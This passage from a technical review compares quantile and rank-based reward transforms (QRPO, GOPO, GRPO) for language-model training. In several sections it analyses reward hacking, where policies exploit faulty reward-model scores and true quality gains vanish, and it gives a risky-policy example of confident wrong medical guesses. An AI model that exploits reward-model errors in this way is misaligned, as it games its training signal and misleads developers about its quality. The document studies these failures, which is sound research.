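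With quantile rewards, the first of these policies raises its mean quantile from 0.5 to 0.5005, and the second hardly changes it. A policy with KL divergence $D$ can raise the mean quantile by at most $\sqrt{D/6}$, because the exponential moments of a uniform variable are no larger than those of a Gaussian with the same variance of 1/12. A divergence of 0.013 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 0.05. The gain disappears as the divergence goes to zero, as Kwa and colleagues prove for light-tailed rewards in general.

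The bound has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the policy's average reward makes the problem worse, because the average can reach the top of the function through a few extreme scores while the policy reduces its KL divergence to almost nothing. They also describe a toy model in which a policy can change the true quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severe each exploit is. With raw rewards, more severe exploits can raise the mean without increasing the divergence. With quantiles, making an exploit more severe earns nothing once it outscores every reference response. (Their theorem shows that harmful policies exist near the reference policy, while the training dynamics determine whether an algorithm finds one.)

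But converting scores to quantiles preserves their order. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the scores equal it exactly except for a random 1% of responses, which receive an extra 100 points. Those responses fill the top 1% of quantiles, though they are no better on average than the rest. The optimal policies for the quantile reward are then as follows.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Mean quantile | Share of output with faulty scores | Mean true quality |
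|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 10% | 1.36 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 5.9 | 0.999 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

At a divergence of 1.3 nats, faulty scores lower the quantile policy's mean quality by only 0.14 from the 1.50 it would reach without errors. A policy that maximizes the raw reward at the same divergence produces responses with faulty scores 43% of the time, and its mean quality rises by just 0.04. As $\beta$ falls, however, the quantile policy concentrates on the top 1% of responses, and its entire gain in true quality disappears while its win rate according to the reward model keeps rising.

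Kwa and colleagues also prove that the same failure occurs with heavy-tailed errors when only responses scoring above a threshold are accepted. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted responses returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. A threshold on the score is also a threshold on its quantile, so the transform cannot change this result. QRPO's optimal policy is equivalent to choosing such a threshold at random, and the thresholds move towards the top as $\beta$ goes to zero, so its gain in true quality disappears too. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

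A quantile therefore stops extreme scores from outweighing the penalty on large policy changes. It works well as long as few errors reach the top quantiles and $\beta$ is not too small. But it can do harm when the extremes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true returns are heavy-tailed. If a transform squeezes its profits into a bounded interval, the agent has no reason to pay attention to huge gains or losses.

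### QRPO's results

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that also train on fixed datasets. DPO and SimPO learned from hard pairwise labels. SimPO (Meng and colleagues, 2024) drops the reference policy from DPO's loss and divides each response's log-probability by its length. REBEL (Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the size of the reward by fitting the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their raw rewards.

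The coding experiment used LeetCode problems, with the share of test cases passed as the reward. Each method trained Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT on 20 of its own solutions per problem. This model had already been trained to follow instructions, but not on preferences. The chat experiments used Llama and Mistral 7B Instruct, the Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback datasets, and the ArmoRM reward model. The chat columns give the win rate against a GPT-4 preview model on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, statistically corrected for response length.

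| Method | LeetCode tests passed (%) | Llama, Magpie-Air (%) | Llama, UltraFeedback (%) | Mistral, Magpie-Air (%) | Mistral, UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| QRPO | 32.7 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |
| DPO | 30.2 | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 26.1 | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| SimPO | 22.3 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |

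QRPO leads or ties in every column. The researchers gave each method the same number of runs, 225 in total, chose the best models on validation prompts, and reported results on separate test prompts. But they trained each configuration only once. The error bars, 1.0 point for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO on LeetCode, come from sampling repeatedly from the same trained model, so they exclude variation between training runs. The LeetCode test set has only about 110 problems, and QRPO's lead of 2.5 points over DPO equals about three fully solved problems.

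REBEL is the natural baseline for judging the transform because it uses raw reward magnitudes, and QRPO beats it everywhere. However, REBEL learns from pairs and QRPO from single responses, and only QRPO puts the rewards for every prompt on the same scale. REBEL was also tuned more coarsely on LeetCode. Its three values of $\beta$ (0.0001, 0.01 and 1) were a factor of 100 apart, so the best value could easily have fallen between them, while QRPO's were only about a factor of three apart. Training REBEL on differences between quantiles would have isolated the effect of the transform, but the baselines did not include this version. The LeetCode rewards also lie between 0 and 1, so the experiment provides little evidence about extreme scores.

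The chat results are less uniform without the length correction. For Mistral on Magpie-Air, QRPO's uncorrected win rate is 46.6%, below DPO's 49.8% and SimPO's 49.9%. For Llama on UltraFeedback, the uncorrected rate is 65.6%, almost 16 points above the corrected figure, which suggests that QRPO's answers there were long.

Matrenok and colleagues also report that QRPO has less length bias. They took the best Llama model from each method on Magpie-Air and compared the length of its responses with the reward implied by the policy, $\beta\log\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Longer responses had higher implied rewards under DPO and SimPO, but not noticeably under QRPO or REBEL. They conjecture that ArmoRM's scores already correct for length, and that turning the scores into binary preferences loses this correction. But on Magpie-Air they ran QRPO with a single reference response per prompt, so its quantile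 reward was also binary: 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference response, and 0 otherwise. Access to finer differences in score therefore can't explain QRPO's lower length bias.

### The number of reference responses

A single reference response per prompt can work because the errors in the estimated quantile average out. A response whose true quantile is 0.9 beats a random reference response 90% of the time, so a binary reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss has a mean of 0.9. The gradient of the squared loss is linear in this target, so the random errors largely cancel over many prompts.

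How much a larger $n$ helps depends on the training data. When the training responses came from the reference model itself, performance rose steadily as Matrenok and colleagues increased $n$. When they came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough for nearly the best result, because most training responses already scored near or above the top of the reference distribution. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on the reference model's own responses overtook training on the stronger model's at a fairly small $n$, but with $\beta = 0.003$ it needed a large $n$ to come close. The main experiments used $n = 1$ for Magpie-Air, 3 for UltraFeedback and 20 for LeetCode.

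Balashankar and colleagues give a guarantee for all responses to a prompt at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no estimated quantile is off by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The 95% confidence bound on the error in an estimated quantile is 0.30 with 20 reference responses and 0.14 with 100. The loss divides this error by $\beta$ when it sets the target for the log-ratio, so the effect on training depends on $\beta$. An error of 0.1 shifts the target by 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 333 at $\beta = 0.0003$.

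QRPO's best chat results came from $\beta = 0.0003$, where the policy can't come close to its targets. With one reference response, the initial target for $\beta\log\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 0.0024 for a response that wins and −0.9976 for one that loses. The first updates therefore almost entirely make losing responses less likely, and the model has to generalize from them to better ones. Matrenok and colleagues saw fast improvement followed by sharp degradation at this setting, and they advise against it for models that must keep many different skills. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a dataset whose preferred and rejected responses had mean quantiles of 0.91 and 0.45, training raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, as expected from the threshold of 0.77. So the tenfold cap describes the conservative setting well, but it is of little use for understanding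 the policies with the highest chat scores.

The reference responses also become less useful once the policy improves on them, since nearly all its responses then have a quantile of 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest several rounds of training, each using the latest policy as the reference. They show that, for a fixed reward, $N$ rounds at $\beta$ lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta/N$. If developers instead recompute the quantiles against each new reference, the caps multiply, so two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ can make a response 100 times as likely as it was originally, compared with 20 times if they keep the first quantiles.

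### Transforms on top of the quantile

The uniform distribution is only a starting point. For any function $f$ of the quantile, the constant becomes

$$Z_f = \int_0^1 e^{f(u)/\beta}\,du$$

and QRPO can use $f$ whenever this integral is finite. The inverse normal distribution function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns the quantiles back into a bell curve, with $Z_f = e^{1/(2\beta^2)}$. It restores a regular version of the lost tail and removes the cap, so the same $\beta$ has a very different effect. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy is 50 nats from the reference policy, and it takes $\beta = 0.62$ to return to 1.3 nats. The logit has even heavier tails than $\Phi^{-1}$, and its constant is infinite for every $\beta \le 1$.

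The logarithm gives $Z_f = \beta/(\beta+1)$ and an optimal policy that multiplies each probability by $(1/\beta+1)\,u^{1/\beta}$. This is exactly the distribution of the best of $N = 1/\beta+1$ responses from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is best-of-11 sampling, with a mean quantile of 0.92 and a divergence of 1.49 nats, close to the plain quantile's 0.90 and 1.30. Matrenok and colleagues prove more generally that, for smooth increasing functions with a finite value and a positive slope at $u = 1$, the optimal policies converge as $\beta$ shrinks, once $\beta$ is rescaled by the slope. In preliminary experiments, though, the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile. In practice, a response below every sampled reference has an estimated quantile of 0, so its logarithmic reward is minus infinity.

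Balashankar and colleagues choose $f$ according to how people will use the model. If an application generates four responses and keeps the best, the policy should produce an excellent response occasionally rather than a good one every time. They calculate that $e^{10u}$, which rises steeply near the top, is almost optimal here, while the plain quantile and its logarithm are further from optimal. If an attacker tries four times and keeps the most harmful response, the bottom of the distribution matters most, and $-e^{-10u}$ is a good choice.

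They tested these functions by training PaLM-2 S with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used 100 reference responses per prompt and a larger PaLM-2 model as the judge. The transformed quantiles improved on the best existing method's best-of-four win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization, and on its win rate under attack by up to 5%.

Their baselines also included PPO with the raw reward, so this comparison isolates the effect of the quantile better than comparing QRPO with REBEL does. At a given KL divergence, the plain quantile had a higher win rate than the baselines on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same win rate as the best baseline on summarization. Win rate favours the quantile reward, which directly maximizes it. But on helpfulness, the judge also gave the quantile-trained policy a higher average raw score. Scoring the reference responses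 took about 29% of the total training time.

Another of their experiments offers weaker support. They added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness training data, then tested the reward models on pairs where the rejected response began with that word. The calibrated reward model chose correctly more often than the uncalibrated one. A quantile transform preserves the order of any two responses to the same prompt, except when it creates ties, so the improvement must have come from some other difference between the two models.

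Balashankar and colleagues also compared their method with GRPO, using 100 responses per prompt for both and holding GRPO's sampling policy fixed. The two had similar win rates when the model answered only once. Like quantiles, GRPO's z-scores put every prompt on a common scale, so the common scale may account for much of the quantile's advantage over raw rewards.

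## Rank-based advantages in online reinforcement learning

GRPO draws a new group of responses from the current policy at every training step and weights each response by its z-score. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), which Choi and colleagues published in February 2026, replaces only the z-score. It sorts the $G$ rewards and assigns evenly spaced advantages, from −2 for the lowest to 2 for the highest. With rank $k=1$ as the lowest,

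$$A_k = -2 + \frac{4(k-1)}{G-1}$$

In a group of eight responses, the advantages are ±2, ±1.43, ±0.86 and ±0.29. As in GRPO, every token of a response gets that response's advantage, and the clipping and KL penalty stay the same.

The fraction $(k-1)/(G-1)$ is the share of the other responses in the group that this one beats. If $w(y)$ is the probability that response $y$ outscores a random response from the current policy, its expected advantage is therefore

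$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid y] = 4\,w(y) - 2$$

for any group size. A response that beats three quarters of the policy's output has an expected advantage of 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* analyses rewards that depend on the rest of the group, including win rates, and finds that the resulting update is in general not the gradient of any objective. With a single reward model this matters less than it might seem, because the response with the highest reward also has the highest win rate.

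### The case for trusting the order

Developers train reward models on comparisons, so Choi and colleagues argue that the models' scores are more reliable for ranking two responses than for measuring how much better one is. GRPO uses both the order and the size of reward differences, while GOPO uses only the order. GOPO therefore turns a small difference in reward into a full step in rank, which Choi and colleagues count as a benefit when the difference is reliable.

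But the order is less reliable when rewards are close. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response only 52% of the time. In a group of eight, GOPO separates adjacent responses by 0.57 whether their rewards differ by 0.1 or by 4. The argument therefore works best for responses whose rewards are well separated. Z-scores can also amplify tiny differences in near-tied groups. *ViRA* (2026) shows that if one of twelve correct responses receives an extra penalty, its z-score is −3.32 no matter how small the penalty is.

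The order can be wrong for larger gaps too. According to *GRRM* (2026), which trains reward models for machine translation, GRPO needs an accurate ranking of the group, and every inversion misleads the update. GOPO depends on the ranking even more, since it has no other information. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that sorting responses by scores from a model that rates each one in isolation may give an inaccurate ranking. They trained a ranking model that reads several responses together and outputs their order.

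### One extreme score among eight

Take the eight rewards used earlier, from 0.2 to 1.6, and suppose that the scorer mistakenly gives the worst response 50 instead of 0.2.

| Correct reward | z-score, correct | z-score, with the error | GOPO, correct | GOPO, with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (scored 50) | −1.63 | 2.65 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.41 | −1.43 | −2.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.75 | −0.41 | −0.86 | −1.43 |
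| 0.9 | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.29 | −0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | −0.38 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| 1.3 | 0.80 | −0.36 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 1.4 | 1.02 | −0.36 | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| 1.6 | 1.46 | −0.34 | 2.00 | 1.43 |

The faulty response's z-score is already at its upper limit, and the error does more damage to the other seven. Their z-scores are all negative, and the best and worst differ by 0.07, compared with 2.43 before the error. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that as one reward grows without limit, its z-score approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ and every other z-score approaches $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$ (−0.38 here), so the differences among the others vanish.

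Those differences determine what the policy learns about the remaining responses. Cui and colleagues show that, for a simplified policy that chooses among the group's responses by a softmax, the gap between two responses' advantages controls how far one update separates them. With a gap of 0.07, GRPO penalizes all seven by nearly the same amount, so the policy learns almost nothing about which are better. Cui and colleagues widen such gaps with a power transform of the standardized scores.

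Under GOPO, each of the seven other responses drops one place and its advantage falls by 0.57, but the differences between them stay the same. The three best still have positive advantages. The faulty response has the largest advantage under either rule, but its share of the group's summed squared advantages falls from 87% with z-scores to 29% with ranks. If the scorer instead gives the worst response −50, GOPO's advantages do not change, because that response was already last. The z-scores of the other seven all become positive, as in the earlier example of a low outlier.

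Replacing the mean with a more robust centre, such as the median, does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues show that dividing by the root mean square distance from that centre still pushes the outlier's advantage towards $\sqrt{G}$, or 2.83 for eight responses, and the others towards zero. If the divisor is a scale that the outlier cannot affect, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. Limiting the outlier's advantage while preserving the contrast among the others requires transforming the individual distances from the centre. Ranking does both by discarding the distances.

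### GOPO's results

Choi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), chat (UltraChat) and following instructions with explicit constraints (Tulu-3 for training, IFEval for testing). At each step the policy generated eight responses to each of 128 prompts. A Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B scored the responses, except in the chat experiment with the 1.7B model, which used the QRM reward model. Both methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

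For summarization and chat, GPT-5 compared a GOPO response with a GRPO response from the same training step. It chose a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the response that won a majority of them won the comparison. Choi and colleagues randomized the order of the two responses and repeated the test at sampling temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The table summarizes their published win rates. The middle column averages over all checkpoints and temperatures, and the last column averages over the three temperatures.

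| Model and task | Range of GOPO's win rate | Average | Average at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summarization | 0.51–0.62 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1.7B, chat | 0.47–0.57 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 4B, summarization | 0.46–0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4B, chat | 0.47–0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 8B, summarization | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 8B, chat | 0.46–0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GOPO wins more often than it loses in every row, but the margins are small. The 8B model's summaries are the clearest success, with all 24 win rates above 0.5. For the same model's chat responses, five of 24 win rates are below 0.5. Choi and colleagues write that GOPO's final policy is "guaranteed to either tie or win" whenever training stops, but their own tables contradict this. Their confidence intervals come from generating responses with several random seeds, so they do not measure how much the results would vary across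 repeated training runs.

GOPO's average reward was higher than GRPO's throughout training, on both training and validation prompts. In summarization, the 8B model trained with GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward at step 100 of 200, and the 1.7B model did so at step 250 of 500. In chat, the 8B model reached it at step 125 of 200. On IFEval, the 1.7B model's best GOPO checkpoint scored higher than its best GRPO checkpoint and came earlier in training. This result does not depend on a judge model, because IFEval uses a program to check whether a response satisfies the constraints. However, choosing the best checkpoint by its test score favours whichever method's scores fluctuate more.

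If reward gaps mislead GRPO, a GOPO policy should produce better responses than a GRPO policy with the same average reward. Choi and colleagues compared the final GRPO policy with the GOPO policy from the step where it matched GRPO's final validation reward. GPT-5 preferred GOPO's responses in 50% to 53% of cases across the five experiments, so the two policies were about equally good at equal reward. GOPO mainly reached that reward sooner, which could result from ranking or from larger updates.

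### The size of the step

In a group of two responses, GRPO's z-scores are 1 and −1 whatever the rewards, and GOPO's advantages are 2 and −2. Both methods use the same information, but GOPO doubles the reward part of the gradient. Since the KL penalty stays the same, this is equivalent to GRPO with twice the learning rate and half the penalty $\beta$. If GOPO learned faster than GRPO in this case, the ranking could not be the reason.

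For larger groups, Choi and colleagues calculate the average squared advantage. It is always 1 for z-scores, because dividing by the standard deviation makes it so. For GOPO it is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 4 for two responses, 1.71 for eight and close to 1.33 for very large groups. Their theorem connects this number to the gradient. Write the reward part of the gradient as $g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i X_i$, where $X_i$ is the gradient contribution of response $i$ before weighting. Subtract the expected value of $g$ given the prompt and the advantages, and call the remainder $\xi$. If the random parts of different $X_i$ are uncorrelated and have the same expected squared length $\sigma_X^2$, the cross terms cancel and

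$$\mathbb{E}\|\xi\|^2 = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{G}\,\overline{A^2}$$

where $\overline{A^2}$ is the average squared advantage. With eight responses, the squared length of this random part is therefore 1.71 times as large under GOPO, and its typical length is 1.31 times as large.

The increase comes from the choice of ±2 as the range, although Choi and colleagues relate it to the even spread of the ranks. For $G$ evenly spaced advantages from $-c$ to $c$, the average square is $c^2(G+1)/(3(G-1))$. With eight responses, a range of ±1.53 would make this equal to GRPO's average square. A range of ±1 would reduce it to 0.43, and the same theorem would then imply smaller gradients for ranking. Wierstra and colleagues had avoided this dependence on the range in evolution strategies by fixing the total absolute weight of their rank-based values.

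When a group has no outlier, GOPO's advantages differ from the z-scores mainly in length. In the example with correct rewards, the correlation between the two is 0.99, so GOPO's advantages are close to the z-scores multiplied by 1.3. For a large group of normally distributed rewards, the correlation is $\sqrt{3/\pi}$, or 0.98. The directions differ greatly only in unusual groups, such as the one with the erroneous score of 50, where the correlation falls to 0.60. Choi and colleagues did not add errors to the rewards or report how often extreme scores occurred, so their experiments do not show how much of the gain came from such groups.

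The experiments also omit the obvious control, GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31, or equivalently GOPO with a range of ±1.53. The longer gradient does not translate directly into a longer step, because Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, which largely cancels a constant factor. Larger advantages would still weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, by about a quarter in a group of eight.

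A comparison at equal KL divergence would have reduced this uncertainty. Choi and colleagues explain that a larger gradient moves the policy away from its starting point faster, because the divergence caused by a small update grows with the square of the step size. In their summarization experiments, divergence rises faster with GOPO than with GRPO. They use a KL budget only to decide how long to train each model size. They set the budget from 500 steps with the 1.7B model and stop each larger model once GOPO's divergence reaches it, usually after about half as many steps. Within each size, they compare GOPO with GRPO at equal steps, by which point GOPO has moved further from its starting point. Balashankar and colleagues do compare at equal divergence, by plotting win rates against KL divergence for their quantile rewards, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports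 that the gains of its GRPO variant remained at matched divergence.

A rough calculation suggests that speed alone may not explain GOPO's results. If GOPO trained just as GRPO does but 1.31 times as fast, it would reach GRPO's final reward after 76% of the steps. It needed 50% in the two summarization experiments and 63% in the 8B chat experiment. But a weaker KL penalty can also raise the reward at which training levels off. If GRPO's reward has already flattened, a policy that levels off at a higher reward can pass it well before 76% of the steps. The win rates are also inconclusive. For the 4B model's summaries, GOPO's average win rate was 0.56 over the first four checkpoints and 0.50 over the last three, as one would expect if GRPO was catching up, but in the 8B chat experiment GOPO's lead was larger at the end than at the start.

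Varying the group size would help distinguish two explanations for GOPO's lead, but Choi and colleagues used eight responses throughout. If GOPO gains mainly from its larger advantages, its lead should be greatest at $G=2$ and shrink as $G$ grows, because the average squared advantage falls towards 1.33. If it gains from resisting outliers, the lead should vanish at $G=2$ once the step sizes match, and could grow in larger groups because they are more likely to contain an extreme score.

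Their appendix does discuss large groups theoretically. It proves that GOPO's gradient never exceeds $2C$, where $C$ is the largest possible length of any $X_i$, and that GRPO's is at most of order $\sqrt{\log G}$ when the z-scores have light tails. Choi and colleagues conclude that GRPO's gradient tends to grow with the group size. But this is only an upper bound, and it is a loose one because it multiplies every response by the group's largest advantage. Since the average squared z-score is 1, a standard inequality gives

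$$\left\|\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_iX_i\right\| \le C\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|A_i| \le C\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2} = C$$

for GRPO at any group size, with no assumption about tails. The bound on GRPO's gradient is thus half the one they prove for GOPO, and there is no growth with $G$ to protect against.

### Other rank rules in training

Niu and colleagues tested a rule that differs from GOPO's only in scale. They replace each reward with the share of the group that the response beats, a number from 0 to 1, and pass these numbers to GRPO as ordinary rewards. Subtracting the mean gives advantages from −0.5 to 0.5. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which for eight responses widens the range to ±1.53. With this division, the method has the same average squared advantage as GRPO and provides the control missing from the GOPO experiments. Some GRPO variants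 skip the division, and Niu and colleagues' formula makes it optional. Without it, the average squared advantage would be only 0.11.

They use ranks because, they argue, reward models produce scores with widely varying ranges, which makes the advantages unstable. This argument applies mainly to the variants that don't divide by the group's standard deviation, since that division already removes differences in range between prompts. Outliers within a group are a problem with or without the division.

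They trained Qwen3-1.7B and evaluated it on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks from many domains. Converting the scores of two existing reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and URM, into ranks improved on GRPO in most domains. Their own ranking model, combined with the same rule, gave the best result in most domains. A more accurate order may therefore help beyond the benefit of ignoring the gaps between scores, but the ranking model was also trained on different data from the other two.

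On mathematics and logic problems, the pure ranking rule did slightly worse than a hybrid that adds a small, rank-based bonus to the score for a correct answer. The hybrid keeps the distinction between right and wrong, which ranks alone can obscure. For example, if all eight answers are correct, ranking still gives four of them negative advantages. Niu and colleagues limit how negative the advantage of a correct answer can be. In these experiments they also ranked correct answers above wrong ones and favoured shorter correct answers, so comparing their results with GRPO's does not isolate the effect of discarding reward gaps.

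In Chen and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, training with normal scores took smaller steps than GRPO. The average squared normal score is 0.84 in a group of eight distinct rewards, and lower with pass/fail rewards. The gains in accuracy from normal scores, if they hold up, therefore cannot come from larger advantages.

The clearest negative result comes from Ajayi and Mitra, whose joke-writing model did much worse when trained with ranks than with z-scores. They had hoped ranks would correct a skew in the z-scores, whose median was −0.48. They believed this skew gave most jokes a negative advantage, so that training mostly suppressed weak jokes instead of reinforcing good ones. After seeing the results, they concluded that the ranks' symmetric distribution had penalized good jokes and rewarded poor ones.

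Neither explanation fits their training loss. The softmax weights are always positive, so the model learns to imitate all 24 jokes for a headline, each in proportion to its weight. A joke with a negative advantage gets a smaller weight, but the model still learns to produce it. The share of negative advantages also hardly changed, from 50.5% with z-scores to 49.9% with ranks.

The flatter weights described earlier offer a simpler explanation. Before this stage, Ajayi and Mitra had trained the model on only the ten best jokes for each headline, and that version had a higher rating than either of the later ones. The next stage brought back the other 14 jokes, and the rank scores gave them 34% of the total weight. Stretching the ranks to the same standard deviation as the z-scores would have reduced that share to 21%. The rank version therefore spent more of its training on jokes that the earlier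 stage had excluded for their lower quality.

Ranking also had less to correct in Ajayi and Mitra's ratings, because the gaps between ratings summarized direct comparisons of every joke with the other 23 for the same headline. A reward model usually scores each response once and on its own, and the case for GOPO depends on the gaps between such scores being unreliable. Ajayi and Mitra also trained offline, with a fixed set of jokes and no negative weights, whereas GOPO samples new responses and lowers the probability of those in the bottom half of each group.

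## What is lost when reward differences lose their size

The rewards in a group have an order, relative gaps and an overall spread. Rank transforms keep only the order. GRPO's z-scores also keep the relative gaps, but dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the spread. The three groups in the table have the same ranks, so GOPO's evenly spaced advantages are identical for all three.

| Rewards | GOPO advantages | z-scores | Softmax target from raw rewards |
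|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0.246, 0.249, 0.251, 0.254 |
| −9, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | −1.73, 0.575, 0.577, 0.580 | 0.00, 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 |

In the second group, one response scores −9 and the other three are nearly tied. If the −9 is accurate, the policy should learn to avoid that response and treat the others alike. Training on z-scores has this effect. But GOPO discards the relative gaps, so it separates 0.91 from 0.93 twice as far as it separates −9 from 0.91. It also makes the 0.91 response less likely, although that response is only 0.02 below the best.

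The first and third groups have the same relative gaps, but the spread is 100 times as large in the third. Ranks and z-scores are the same for both groups. Only the raw softmax target differs, since it is almost flat for the first group but puts 0.64 on the best response in the third. Losing the spread therefore changes how much each prompt counts in training, even when the signal within each prompt is reasonable.

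### Near ties

If the scores were exact, training hard on a near tie would waste effort but still push the policy in the right direction. With noisy scores, the direction itself is unreliable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse this for GRPO. They write each reward as $R_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the response's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the rewards in a group is then about $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same total variance, of which the errors make up

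$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}$$

Suppose the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If true quality within a group has a standard deviation of 1, errors account for 1% of the variance in scores. In a near-tied group, where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.01, they account for 99%. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, the scorer orders a random pair correctly 97% of the time in the first group and 53% in the second. Both groups still produce advantages of the same average size. Without the division, the near-tied group's average squared advantage would be only 1% of the other's.

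Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight responses per prompt and a learned reward model. In some versions, they multiplied the quality reward by a measure of how much a response differed from the others in its group. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o, with and without the division.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, divided | AlpacaEval 2, undivided | Arena-Hard writing, divided | Arena-Hard writing, undivided |
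|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Removing the division improved five of the six results, and the one decline is well within the confidence interval of three to four points. It also increased the variety of the responses in all three versions. On mathematics problems with exact rewards of 0 and 1, the division made little difference, which fits the explanation that the division does harm by amplifying noise. But removing the division also changes the average size of the advantages, and therefore the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, so some of the improvement may come from that change rather than from the lower weight on near ties.

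A rank transform has the same problem with near ties, and removing a division can't fix it because sorting has already erased the spread of the rewards. Hard labels likewise erase the size of the difference within a pair. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs. In one, the better option is far ahead, and the model gives it a 50% chance of being preferred. In the other, the options are almost equal, and the model gives the better one only an 8% chance. The gradient of the pairwise loss is proportional to one minus that chance, so the factor is 0.50 for the pair that matters and 0.92 for the near tie.

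### A policy that usually wins but has a lower mean reward

Discarding magnitudes can also change which policy is best. Suppose a safe policy always earns 1.0, while a risky policy earns 1.1 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The risky policy wins 60% of comparisons against the safe one, but its mean reward is

$$0.6 \times 1.1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.34$$

When the safe policy is the reference, training on quantile rewards maximizes the win rate against it. This favours the risky policy, even though the safe policy has the higher expected reward.

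The example assumes that the model cannot predict whether a risky response will succeed. If it could, it would learn to produce only the responses that receive a reward of 1.1, and training on ranks would teach this just as effectively as training on raw rewards. The assumption holds, for example, when the model guesses confidently at a drug dose that it recalls unreliably. A correct guess reads slightly better than an admission of uncertainty, but a wrong one can do serious harm.

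Ranking within a group leads to the same choice. If the policy takes the risk in a share $p$ of its responses and ties count as half a win, a safe response beats a random response from the policy with probability $0.5 - 0.1p$, and a risky one with probability $0.6 - 0.1p$. The risky response is ahead by 0.1 for every $p$. Without the KL penalty, GOPO would therefore push the policy towards risk until it took the risk every time.

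Z-scores only partly prevent this. If a group of eight contains one risky response and seven safe ones, the risky response gets a z-score of 2.65 when it pays off and −2.65 when it fails. Its expected z-score is

$$0.6 \times 2.65 - 0.4 \times 2.65 = 0.53$$

so GRPO also encourages the risk, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a gain of 0.1 count as much as a loss of 11. As risky responses become more common, more groups contain both a 1.1 and a −10. In those groups the small gain counts for almost nothing, and GRPO discourages the risk. With eight responses and no KL penalty, the two effects balance when the policy takes the risk about 15% of the time. Without the division, the lone risky response has an expected advantage of −3.80, and the policy stays safe.

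The risky policy is the right choice if the goal is to win pairwise comparisons, as it is on some leaderboards, but not if the size of a failure matters.

### What comparisons cannot recover

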